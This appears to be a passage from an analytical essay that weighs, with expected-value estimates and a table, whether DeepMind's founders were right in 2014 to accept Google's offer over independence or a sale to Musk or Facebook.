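The extremes in the table give a similar break-even. If independence could only have led to its best case (+7) or its worst (−5.5), the best case would need a 44% chance for independence to match Google. The same calculation gives 52% for Musk and 65% for Facebook. Facebook's figure is the highest because even its best case is only a little better than what Google did.

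### The safest owner and the best available choice

So far the comparison has assumed that each alternative would have gone through. But in January 2014 the founders were choosing which deal to attempt, and the attempt could fail. Google's offer was ready to sign. Turning it down for something better was worthwhile only if the gain, multiplied by the chance of getting it, outweighed the risk of ending up with something worse.

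DeepMind had enough cash for about two years, so if a deal with Facebook or Musk had collapsed, it would have remained independent and looked for investors. If it had failed to find them, it would have had to sell from a weak position, which scores −1 by the reasoning above. The table uses each option's average score across the yardsticks. The chances for Musk and independence are the earlier estimates. The 80% for Facebook is a guess, because Facebook had the money but might have had to improve its terms for DeepMind's investors.

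| First choice | Value if it worked | Chance of working | Value if it failed | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0 | close to 100% | | 0 |
| Independence | +0.1 | 75% | −1 | −0.2 |
| Musk | −0.5 | 10% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Facebook | −0.4 | 80% | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Accepting Google's offer has the highest expected value, because a one in four chance of a forced sale is enough to cancel the small advantage that independence would have if it worked.

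Trying to sell to Musk scores the same as staying independent, because the attempt would nearly always have failed and left DeepMind independent. His merits as an owner therefore hardly affect the result, and would have justified the attempt only if he had rated above about +1.6 on a scale with a maximum of +2. Someone who thought in 2014 that Musk would be clearly safer than Page could still have advised Hassabis to sell to Google.

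The case against trying for independence is much weaker. The attempt would have been worth the risk if a funded, independent DeepMind rated above +0.33 instead of +0.1, and plenty of reasonable people would rate it that high. The comparison also depends on whether the founders could have gone back to Google. If Google had waited a year and then offered somewhat weaker terms, failure might have lost them only a quarter of a point, and trying for independence would have been about as good as selling at once.

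Google might well not have waited, since it already had Hinton and Google Brain and could have hired DeepMind's researchers one at a time. The choice must also have looked easier to the founders than it does now, because Google was offering the ethics board and the military ban they had asked for, and they could not know that the board would meet only once.
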